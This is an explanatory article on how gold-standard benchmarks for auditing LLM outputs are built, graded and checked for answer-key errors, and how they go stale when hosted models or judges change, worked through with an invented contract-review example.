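# How gold-standard benchmarks for auditing LLM outputs are built, and how they go stale after model updates

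## What a gold-standard benchmark consists of, and which parts can change

A gold-standard benchmark is a set of tasks with trusted answers or grading rules. People use it to check whether they can rely on the outputs of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To audit those outputs, they run the model, or a product built on it, on the tasks and measure how often the results are acceptable. This helps them decide whether to buy the product, whether to release it, and how much of its work a person still has to check. NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft guidance on such evaluations in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance is for technical staff at companies that deploy AI systems, at developers and at outside evaluators, and NIST expects evaluation results to inform purchasing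 too.

A score depends on several parts, and the people running the audit usually control only some of them. Suppose a company has built a system that reads supplier contracts and reports their termination terms (who may end the contract, on how much notice, and at what cost). To test it, a team collects 400 contracts, and a lawyer writes down the correct terms for each. In May the system passes on 352 of the 400, or 88%. In July the team reruns the same contracts, having changed nothing, and the system passes on 332, or 83%.

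The company and its numbers are made up, but benchmarks of this kind exist. CUAD, a contract-understanding dataset, holds 510 labelled contracts of 25 types. Law students labelled them and experienced attorneys reviewed the labels, at an estimated cost of about $2 million, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025). At that cost, a team would be reluctant to discard the benchmark just because a score changed.

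### From item to score

Each of the 400 tasks is an item, which consists of an input (a contract and the question about termination) and a means of grading the output. The lawyer's note on a contract is that item's reference answer, and the 400 notes together are the answer key. The pipeline is the whole system under audit, including the language model, its prompts, tools and memory, and the code that runs them. The pipeline turns each input into an output, and a grader compares the output with the reference answer and records a pass or a fail. The score is the share of outputs that pass.

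A grader is whatever turns an output into a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is cheap and repeatable but brittle, so a rule that looks for "90 days" will fail an output that says "ninety days". People handle such cases easily, but they are slow and expensive. A language model used as a grader, or judge, falls between the two. The team in the example uses a judge, which receives the contract system's answer and the lawyer's, then marks the system's answer pass or fail. Judges sometimes fail correct outputs and pass wrong ones, so auditors track two rates: sensitivity, the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of wrong outputs that it fails.

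Some tasks, such as summarising the risks in a contract, have no single right answer. To grade them, the grader needs a rubric, a written list of criteria for an open-ended output. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), defines a rubric as also having discrete scoring levels, with explicit requirements for each, and being developed with help from domain experts.

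Faults in a benchmark can obscure the ability it is meant to measure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness (the code, prompts and settings used to run a model on a task), the same model scored 95%. Because the repairs and the new harness were introduced together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the 53-point gain.

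### How far two experts agree

An answer key is "gold" if competent people would accept it. Anthropic proposes checking whether two domain experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on an item. Raw agreement is a poor measure when most verdicts are passes, because two careless graders who pass nearly everything will also agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement.

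Suppose two lawyers independently mark the same 200 outputs of the contract system. They agree on 180 of them, which is 90%, and each passes 85%. If each handed out passes at that rate at random, both would pass an output with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and both would fail it with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Agreement by chance is the sum, 0.745. Kappa is the agreement the lawyers achieved beyond chance, as a fraction of the most they could have achieved beyond it:

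$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} = \frac{0.155}{0.255} \approx 0.61$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The counts explain why 0.61 is so much lower than 90%. Both lawyers pass 160 outputs and both fail 20. On the other 20 they disagree, with each lawyer failing ten that the other passes. Each lawyer therefore fails 30 outputs, and the other disagrees on a third of them. This matters because an audit exists largely to find failures.

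Kappa depends partly on the pass rate. If each lawyer had passed half the outputs, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Reports of kappa should therefore include the raw agreement and the pass rates. A high kappa also doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are correct, since two lawyers can share a misreading.

### Hosted models and their names

In the example, the pipeline's model and the judge are both hosted, meaning they run on a provider's computers and the team's code sends them requests over the internet. The team calls each one through an endpoint, which is the address and model name under which the provider serves it. The team has no copy of either model, and model names vary in how much they guarantee about the model being served.

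An alias is a name that the provider may point at newer versions. A snapshot is a name, usually dated, meant to stay on one version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the company moving its alias `chat-latest` to a newer model on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026. Google switches its "latest" names with every new release of the model concerned and promises two weeks' notice by email. You can't tell whether a name is an alias or a snapshot by looking at it. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its snapshot names in between (*Model IDs and versioning*). OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version", and the only name it offers, `gpt-6-astra`, has no date.

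Even a true snapshot doesn't fix everything that affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic commits to keeping the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, constant for each model name. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change, and occasionally they shift its behaviour slightly. A silent update is a change to what an endpoint serves that the provider doesn't announce to the people calling it.

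Many pipelines are also agentic, meaning that the model works in a loop where it calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, perhaps dozens of times for one item. An agentic version of the contract system might search the company's files for amendments, open each one, work out the last date for giving notice and enter it in a database. The reference answer for such an item may be a test or an end state instead of a text. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Each tool is another thing that can change between May and July, and an early mistake can carry through all the later steps.

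### Four explanations for five points

*The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers of coding agents who see a composite score move by a few percentage points and cannot tell why. The contract team can't tell why its score fell either. The cause could be the answer key, the grader, the pipeline or chance.

The answer key can cause a score to change even though nobody edited it. Say the lawyer missed an amendment that lengthens the notice period from 60 days to 90, so the key lists 60. In May the system missed the amendment too, answered 60 and passed. If the model has since improved and now finds the amendment, it answers 90 and fails. If enough items have errors like this, the system's score falls even though its answers have improved.

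The grader may also have become stricter, even though its name hasn't changed, so that it now fails answers that give the right notice period but no clause number. The score could then drop even if the contract system's outputs were identical in both months. Auditors call a grader's consistent tendency to score lower than a reference grader its severity.

The pipeline may really have got worse. The provider may have replaced the model or changed how it serves the same one. For instance, a shorter limit on input length would cut off the last pages of long contracts, where termination clauses often appear. Most people assume the pipeline has got worse, and this is the only one of the four explanations in which the company's users are worse off.

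Results can also vary by chance, because both a model and a judge can give different outputs to the same input on different days. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that some variation remains even when the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, is set to zero. One source is the way a provider batches requests together.

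### How precise is 88%?

The standard error of a score measures how much the score would typically vary by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a far larger population of items that the auditors could have used. For pass-or-fail results with pass rate $p$ on $n$ items,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{400}} \approx 0.016$$

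or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, about 3.2 points, so May's result is 88% with an interval from 84.8% to 91.2%. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh sets of 400 contracts, about 95% of the intervals it computed this way would contain the system's true pass rate.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes *generalized accuracy*, performance across all questions similar to those in the benchmark, from *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set alone. The margin of 3.2 points applies to generalized accuracy and is too wide for benchmark accuracy. July's 83% has a margin of about 3.7 points either way, so the May and July intervals overlap, but this doesn't establish that the fall was due to chance. Both runs used the same 400 contracts, so a lucky or unlucky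 choice of contracts affected both alike and cannot by itself explain the lower score. Chance could explain the fall only through variation from run to run, and to judge that the team has to compare the two runs item by item.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If the team had written four questions about each of 100 contracts, one badly scanned contract could spoil four items at once. In the extreme case, where all four items about a contract always pass or fail together, the benchmark would contain only 100 independent observations and the interval would double to about 6.4 points. When Miller corrected for this in DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

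Small benchmarks need a different formula. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of evaluations with known true pass rates and found that at 100 items the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a system passes 20 items out of 20, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. They recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software computes. For 352 passes out of 400, it runs from 84.4% to 90.8%, so the choice of formula makes little difference at that size.

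### Three ways of going stale

The May run is the team's baseline, the recorded first run that it compares later runs against. A benchmark or a result is stale when a change in some part means that it no longer supports the conclusion people drew from it. This can happen in three ways.

The answers may be wrong or outgrown. The overlooked amendment is an example of a wrong answer that did no visible harm until a better system came along. Anthropic reports a case of an outgrown answer, in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed an item because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the simulated customer better than the expected solution. A whole benchmark can also be outgrown. Models may have seen its items or answers in training (contamination) and then score higher than they would on unseen items. Or the best systems may all score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes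 between them (saturation). A saturated benchmark is stale for choosing between two strong models, but it can still be good for detecting when a system has started to fail at things it used to do.

The grader may have changed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that comparisons across versions or points in time must use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. Otherwise, the results partly reflect differences in judging. If the judge is a hosted model, its provider can update it without the team changing anything. One safeguard is to have the judge re-score an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with fixed human grades, on a schedule.

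Finally, the score may describe a system that the provider no longer serves. Sometimes the provider announces the change. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company regularly retires older models and notifies affected customers. Sometimes the service changes but keeps its name. May's score of 88% is then still correct for May, but it may not hold for the system the company's staff are using in July, even if the answer key is flawless and the judge has not changed. If the contract pipeline and its judge both call the same endpoint, a single update changes both at once.

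## Choosing the items and writing the reference answers

The contract team decides which contracts go into the benchmark and what goes in the answer key, though it controls neither its hosted model nor its hosted judge. Official guidance helps little with these decisions because the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover how to build evaluations. Most practical knowledge therefore comes from people who have built one and written up how they did it.

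### The decision and the population

An audit should be designed around a decision that its result could change. In the invented example, suppose the company is deciding whether staff can act on the system's termination terms without a lawyer reading the contract. The items then have to be contracts that staff would otherwise send to a lawyer. The reference answers have to include everything staff would act on, such as the date a notice period runs from as well as its length. An error that locks the company into another year of an expensive contract matters more than one that makes it give notice a week early.

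The population is the full set of outputs that the decision covers. Here, it is the terms the system will report for every supplier contract that staff submit over the next year. Those contracts don't exist yet, so the team draws at random from a list of recent ones and accepts some risk that the mix will change. If the team chose contracts that were easy to collect or grade, it would be measuring a different population. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes this problem in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects. Its builders kept only projects whose output a person could judge by looking or listening, so it leans heavily towards multimedia work.

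A random sample contains few rare cases, and those may matter most. If 3% of the company's contracts have amendments, 400 random contracts will include about 12. The team can add more contracts with amendments. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) oversampled rare categories for a benchmark of how AI models handle news, so that they could measure expert agreement on those categories.

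After oversampling, the overall score needs reweighting. Say 40 of the 400 contracts have amendments, and the system passes on 28 of those and on 324 of the other 360. That gives 352 passes, or 88%. Weighting each group by its share of real use gives

$$0.97 \times \frac{324}{360} + 0.03 \times \frac{28}{40} = 0.873 + 0.021 = 0.894$$

or 89.4%. The team should report the 70% on amended contracts separately, because a weight of 3% all but hides it.

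### Where items come from

Production logs, the records of what users submitted, give the most realistic items. Goldfarb and colleagues keep real users' questions nearly unchanged, because a set of only polished expert questions would miss important failures. Logged contracts cost little to collect, though lawyers still have to write the answers. The contracts also stay out of training data, provided the model's supplier doesn't train on what its customers send. Real work can also be cheap to buy. According to Brand and Burnham, freelancers sold old projects to the Remote Labor Index for an average of $41 each, when the original client had paid about $600.

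Experts can write cases that logs lack, but these cases cost much more and may be unusual. Professionals devised the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, and its builders used language models to help make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, a survey of benchmark faults by Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), similarly warns that items builders add because a current model fails them reflect that model's weaknesses at the time and may not represent the task.

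Public material is inexpensive and often comes with answers, but models may have trained on both the material and the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for this problem on a set of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories. GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the task's wording. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier.

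Model-generated items cost almost nothing, but Gevers and colleagues report that these items are often biased and not representative enough for complex tasks. They are more useful for controlled comparisons. For example, the contract team could copy a real contract and change the notice period from 60 days to 90. The edit determines the new reference answer, 90 days, so the team can check whether the system's answer changes to match.

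For the contract audit, a sensible mix would be a random draw from the logs for the overall score, extra amended contracts for the rare cases, and altered copies, scored separately. Some items should stay the same from one audit to the next. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of their items fixed, so that they can compare results over time, and to refresh the rest. They don't publish any of the items, so that vendors can't tune their models to the test.

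### How many items

The standard-error formula that gave a margin of 3.2 points for 400 contracts gives a much wider one for a subgroup of 40:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{40}} \approx 0.10$$

or about 10 points either way. Halving a margin takes four times as many items, so the team would need about 160 amended contracts to get within 5 points. For 35 passes out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 73.9% to 94.5%. Bowyer and colleagues mention FrontierMath, which has around 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. A score for a category that small tells you almost nothing. The team should therefore list the subgroups that it will make separate decisions about, choose a size for each, and let those sizes determine the total.

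A run with no failures leaves some doubt as well. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance that all 400 contracts pass is $(1-q)^{400}$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/400} \approx 0.0075$$

or about 0.75%, which would mean 75 wrong answers in 10,000 contracts. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same figure. For 40 amended contracts, a clean run still allows a failure rate of about 7%.

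### GDPval, a benchmark written by professionals

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, is among the best-documented benchmarks that experts have written from scratch. It tests whether models can do professional work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations using economic data rather than any company's logs. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, the mainly computer-based occupations with the largest total pay. That gave 44 occupations with 30 tasks each, or 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public.

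The task writers had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. It also sought variety within occupations, recruiting lawyers from different practice areas and sizes of firm, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). Each writer supplied a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable (the finished work). A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

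A model screened every submission for problems such as missing files, but the experts could overrule it. A generalist then checked the task against the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation checked that the task was representative and that a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. Another reviewer worked with the writer until the task met the standard. Each task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. Even so, the expert graders later rated about 8% of tasks as underspecified.

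GDPval uses expert rankings rather than a conventional answer key. An expert from the occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them the task writer's. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the headline results, three graders each judged three attempts by every model at all 220 public tasks, which comes to 1,980 comparisons and about 2,000 hours of expert time per model. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's outputs sometimes included its name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

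Pairs of experts who graded the same output agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Picking winners at random would give 50%. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading.

The best model in the first tests, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human deliverable in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, Brand and Burnham put the top score at 74%. The score only compares outputs with one professional's work, so it doesn't show that 74% of them were fit to use. It also counts every loss equally. When other experts re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated the output catastrophic about 3% of the time and better than the human's 23% of the time. An audit for serious errors needs graders to record how severe each failure is.

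GDPval's tasks are also ageing. Brand and Burnham found that more than half depend on live web research and that two already had broken links. About 5% are set at a date that has since passed. One of these is to write an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier in hindsight.

### Instructions for the experts

Most questions about a contract's termination terms have a right answer, so the contract team can have a proper answer key. Before anyone writes it, the lawyers need instructions that settle recurring choices, such as whether "three months" counts as 90 days and which document prevails when an amendment conflicts with the original. Goldfarb and colleagues drafted their standards from interviews with senior experts, asked raters to give a reason for each judgement, and treated persistent disagreement as a sign that a definition was unclear. Two experts agreed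 well on what type of source an AI answer had cited, scoring 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does. They agreed less on the direction of any political lean, scoring 0.65, just under the required 0.67.

Language models can help find weak spots in the instructions before experts spend time on them. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models from several providers label the same material using draft instructions, and a formula measures how much they disagree on each piece:

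$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

$n$ is the number of models and $p_c$ is the share of them that chose label $c$. $D$ is 0 when all models agree and 1 when each gives a different label. If three models read a notice period as 60 days and a fourth reads it as 90, $D$ is about 0.41. Models can agree on a wrong answer, so experts should check some items with low $D$ too.

### One expert or several

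In the invented example, one lawyer wrote all 400 answers. If that lawyer is right 90% of the time, about 40 answers are wrong, and even a perfect contract system would score only about 90%. Suppose instead that three equally good lawyers answer separately and the team takes the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972$$

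or 97.2%, which leaves about 11 wrong answers. Shared mistakes remove the gain. If the same amendments are missing from all three lawyers' files and this causes all their errors, the majority is right only 90% of the time. If half of each lawyer's errors are common to all three and the rest are independent, the figure is about 94%.

The team can get the same benefit with fewer readings by using a third lawyer only when the first two disagree. On a question with two possible answers, a third lawyer can't change the majority when the first two agree. Two lawyers who are each right 90% of the time will disagree on about 18% of contracts, or 72 of the 400. Sending only those to a third lawyer still gives a key that is 97.2% right, with 872 readings instead of 1,200. This method is called blind double annotation with adjudication. The first two lawyers must not see each other's answers, and the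 adjudicator should reach a view before seeing either. On about four contracts, the first two lawyers will give the same wrong answer, and this method won't catch the error.

The second reading is worth paying for in this audit, although *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) seems to point the other way. In that study, for a fixed budget, rating more documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice. When systems are being ranked, rating errors that affect them all alike tend to average out over many items. But the contract team is measuring an absolute pass rate, which stays wrong however many contracts with bad reference answers the team adds.

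Another check is to hide items with known answers among an annotator's ordinary work. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes this method at a health hotline in Mozambique, where three annotators transcribed and translated calls. Each batch of 30 recordings contained three that doctors or other trusted staff had already annotated. Khan chose this over measuring agreement because, with only three annotators, a shared mistake looks like consensus. Three items per batch are enough to catch careless work but not to rank good annotators, because even after ten batches, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

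Khan also gave annotators honest ways out, such as "I'm unsure", because people who lack that option will make something up.

### When experts legitimately disagree

Raters can disagree even when the instructions are good. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives examples, from toxicity to factuality, where an item has several correct ratings depending on how the rater reads the instructions. Sometimes even experts can't settle which label is right. For *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three psychology experts compared two competing labels, one from an existing human answer key and one from a language model, for each of 101 texts describing people's thoughts. Each expert's choices were split almost evenly between the human and model labels, and the experts agreed little with one another (0.20 on a version of kappa for several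 raters).

Goldfarb and colleagues refer such cases to a larger group of experts and, if that fails, take a majority vote. They acknowledge that a single label then hides an ambiguity that may matter. If a contract requires "reasonable notice" and lawyers could defend either 30 or 60 days, the answer key can instead accept both. For a quantity, such as the estimated cost of leaving early, it can accept a range. Experts need to set limits for both methods in advance, or the key will gradually come to accept wrong answers.

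The key can also store the distribution of expert answers, so that a 6–4 split looks different from a 10–0 one. This takes many more raters. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings based on five real datasets to find the mix of items and raters that could reliably tell two models apart with the fewest ratings. Summarising the results in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) report that adding items usually helps most when only the majority answer counts, while capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten raters per item. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the balance of items and raters suits the measure. In other simulations, reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters for a chatbot-safety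 dataset from 40 to 100.

Much of this research concerns judgements such as whether a comment is offensive, where the spread of opinion is itself of interest. The contract company wants a warning that the term is uncertain, and has little use for a system that reproduces lawyers' disagreements. The answer key could therefore accept either period if the output flags the ambiguity.

Excluding disputed items is simpler, but it changes what the benchmark measures. Suppose lawyers can't agree on 20 of the 400 contracts, and the system passes on 10 of those and 342 of the other 380. Dropping the 20 raises the score from 88% to 90%, although the system is no better. The result now applies only to contracts that lawyers agree about, and staff can't tell whether a new contract is one of them. Exclusion makes sense for a broken item, such as an illegible scan that nobody would submit, but disputed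 contracts should stay in the benchmark with a separate score.

### Recording who decided what

For each item, the team should record its source, each original independent answer with the name of the person who gave it, and the adjudicator's decision, with the reason and the clause it rests on. Researchers have often left out even basic details. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined machine-learning papers and found that, of those that used their own human annotation, only a slim majority gave the number of annotators. Khan's team began with a tool that let anyone overwrite an answer and kept no history of changes. It now freezes a copy of each known answer when an annotator receives the item, so a later correction can't silently change an old score.

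The contract team needs the same kind of record. When the system answers 90 days in July and the key lists 60, the team can check whether the lawyer considered the amendment and rejected it or never saw it.

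## Finding errors in the answer key

If each lawyer is right 90% of the time, even two independent readings and an adjudicator would leave about 11 wrong answers in a key of 400. The contract team relied on one lawyer, so it should expect more. Auditing a finished key means looking for those errors. This matters more as the system improves, because a good system makes few mistakes of its own.

### What a flawed key does to a strong system's score

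Suppose that 24 of the 400 reference answers, or 6%, are wrong, and that the contract system gives the right terms 95% of the time, however good or bad the key is. Suppose also that a wrong answer from the system never matches a wrong answer in the key. The system then passes only when the key and the system are both right, so its expected score is

$$0.94 \times 0.95 = 0.893$$

or about 89%. The other 10.7% of items are recorded failures. On 5.7% of items (0.06 × 0.95) the system was right and the key was wrong, so errors in the key account for 53% of the recorded failures. For a system with a true accuracy of 80%, the same key would account for only 19% of them.

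The assumption about matching errors often fails in practice. The lawyer and the system may both overlook the same amendment, for example. Suppose the key is wrong on 24 of 400 contracts, and the system makes 20 mistakes, 12 of which repeat a mistake in the key. Grading against the key marks those 12 wrong answers as correct and marks the system's correct answers on the other 12 contracts as wrong. The score is 380 out of 400, or 95%, which matches the system's true accuracy even though 24 of the verdicts are wrong.

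### Asking experts to redo the answers

The most direct audit is to have experts work through the items again. The classic case is MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that students had collected from free online sources. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had 14 experts re-annotate 100 random questions from each subject, producing a 5,700-question set called MMLU-Redux. The experts first checked whether the question and the options were clear, then how many options were correct and, if only one was, whether it matched the key. They traced questions to their original sources where they could.

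More than 9% of the sampled questions had an error. After weighting subjects by size, the estimated error rate for all of MMLU was 6.49%. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had an error, and about a third had a wrong answer in the key. One key listed sending in EU and US army teams as the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks. Many errors were mechanical, such as when someone cut five options to four and dropped the correct one, or when software split a long question so that part of it became option A.

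Of the methods here, only re-annotating a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how many items have errors that experts can recognise. The estimate can be rough, though. If the contract team had a second lawyer redo 100 of its 400 contracts and found six wrong answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Re-annotation also leaves errors in the unsampled items and misses mistakes that the new experts share with the old ones. The experts may also disagree on what counts as an error. On five of the worst MMLU subjects, kappa between annotators ranged from 0.64 to 1.0.

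MMLU-Redux also offers some evidence on whether models give the wrong answers found in a key. In professional law and formal logic, models scored about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the answers. Another possible explanation in law is that many of the faulty questions don't specify that US law applies, and a model that assumes it does can reach the key's answer without having seen it.

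### Sending people where models disagree

Experts' time is expensive, so several teams use models to choose what the experts read. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers, removed badly written questions and called the cleaned sets platinum benchmarks. For most of the fifteen, more than half of the models' recorded failures were due to faults in the benchmark, which is roughly consistent with the arithmetic above.

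The cleaning also exposed real failures that people had dismissed as noise. On most of the platinum benchmarks, no model scored 100%. Several models failed a question about someone who regrets stirring coffee with a pen "because it got full of ink", taking "it" to mean the pen instead of the coffee.

This method can't find an error when every model agrees with the key. The models might all read an ambiguous question the way its author did, or make the same mistake as the author. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their error counts as lower bounds.

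An audit of MedCalc-Bench went further and had a model recompute the answer key. The benchmark asks models to work out medical scores, such as a patient's risk of stroke, from clinical notes. For the original labels, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note and a script calculated the score. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, gave all 1,047 test items to an agent that could search the web and run code but couldn't see the original labels. The agent ran five times on each item, and a new label generally counted only if at least four runs agreed.

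This produced 887 new labels. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 were "can't be computed from the notes" rather than a score. These 286 labels make up 27% of the test set, hence the estimate that at least 27% of the original labels are likely wrong or incomputable.

Three physicians then worked through 50 of these 286 disputed items, one physician per item, in most cases without seeing either label. The recomputed labels agreed with the physician on 37 items (74%) and the original labels on 10 (20%). Because the 50 came from the disputed items, neither percentage describes the whole test set. If the original labels were right on 20% of all 286 disputed items, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. That is somewhat below 27%, but the physicians' blind check didn't cover the other 761 labels. Those include 160 items on which the agent's runs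 reached no consensus, and they may well contain many errors.

On the 887 relabelled items, four frontier models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. But physicians had confirmed few of the corrected labels, so part of the gain may come from mistakes these models share with the relabelling agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Running the agent five times doesn't remove mistakes the model makes every time.

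Some of the original errors came from misreading the notes. In one case, GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. Others came from the scripts, one of which counted a value twice when computing the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. A faulty script can spoil every item that uses it, and MedCalc-Bench has about 19 test items per calculator, so it makes sense to test the scripts themselves. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, a separate audit from March 2026, compared all 55 calculators with their clinical sources and wrote a set of tests for each.

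Recomputing a label doesn't help when the item has no single answer. Many of the notes cover several visits, and the question doesn't specify which visit the score is for.

### Statistical flags from many models

With results from enough models, statistics can pick out suspect items before anyone reads them. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If a single ability lies behind that average, then models that do well overall should also be more likely to pass any particular item. Let $X_j$ be 1 if a model passes item $j$ and 0 if it fails, and let $S$ be the model's total score. Across models, the correlation

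$$r_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, S)}{\sigma_{X_j}\,\sigma_S}$$

should be positive, and a negative value is a warning.

The overlooked amendment would produce such a warning. Suppose six contract systems have overall scores of 60, 65, 70, 80, 85 and 90. The three weaker systems miss the amendment and pass by giving the faulty key's answer of 60 days, while the three stronger ones find it, answer 90 days and fail. The correlation between passing this item and overall score is about −0.93.

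Truong and colleagues add two signals based on how results on one item relate to results on every other item. The first is the average tetrachoric correlation, which treats each pass or fail as showing whether a hidden continuous score is above or below a cut-off. The second is a scalability coefficient, which measures whether the item is related to the rest of the benchmark more strongly than expected by chance.

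Reviewers, most of them specialists, checked the 50 items that the tetrachoric flag ranked as most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. Up to 84% of the 50 items in a benchmark had real flaws. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, many of the flaws were in the grader, which accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second afterwards.

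These flags miss errors in items that every model passes or every model fails, because there is no variation to correlate. They can also pick out sound items that test a different skill from the rest. On GSM8K, each signal ranked many of the known errors near the top but found few more further down, and the three signals flagged different items.

The method also needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations, which is feasible for a public benchmark with a leaderboard. The contract team has results from one system and would have to send confidential contracts to dozens more, so a second lawyer is probably cheaper.

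### Agents that inspect the whole task

Models can also look for faults by comparing the parts of a task. Older models did this badly. When Gema and colleagues asked models to find the errors in MMLU-Redux, the most sensitive set-up detected 84% of them but also raised many false alarms. The 2026 audits use much stronger models and give them more to inspect.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and computing environment, and asks it to find inconsistencies. On ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors later confirmed. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution read another, a mismatch that several rounds of human review had missed.

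A second test used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BixBench. Experts had independently revised 17 of these, fixing what Tu and colleagues counted as 24 separate issues. Five models together identified 20 of the 24, while the best single model found 13. The full audit cost less than $15, but it produced 383 findings, including duplicates, that someone has to sort through.

The experts' list can't show how many of the remaining findings were false, because the experts missed things too. One reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged this, which the experts had missed, but none flagged an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio". Experts may not notice when an instruction leaves out a step they take for granted. Models are good at spotting such gaps but weaker on a field's unwritten conventions.

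The largest of these audits, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), covered 168 benchmarks and 34,285 tasks. It used an agent that opens a task's files, runs commands and cites evidence for each fault it reports. The agent found a major fault in 25.7% of tasks, ranging from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety. These faults include unclear instructions and missing software as well as wrong answers in the key. In mathematics, about two-thirds of the major faults concerned the instructions.

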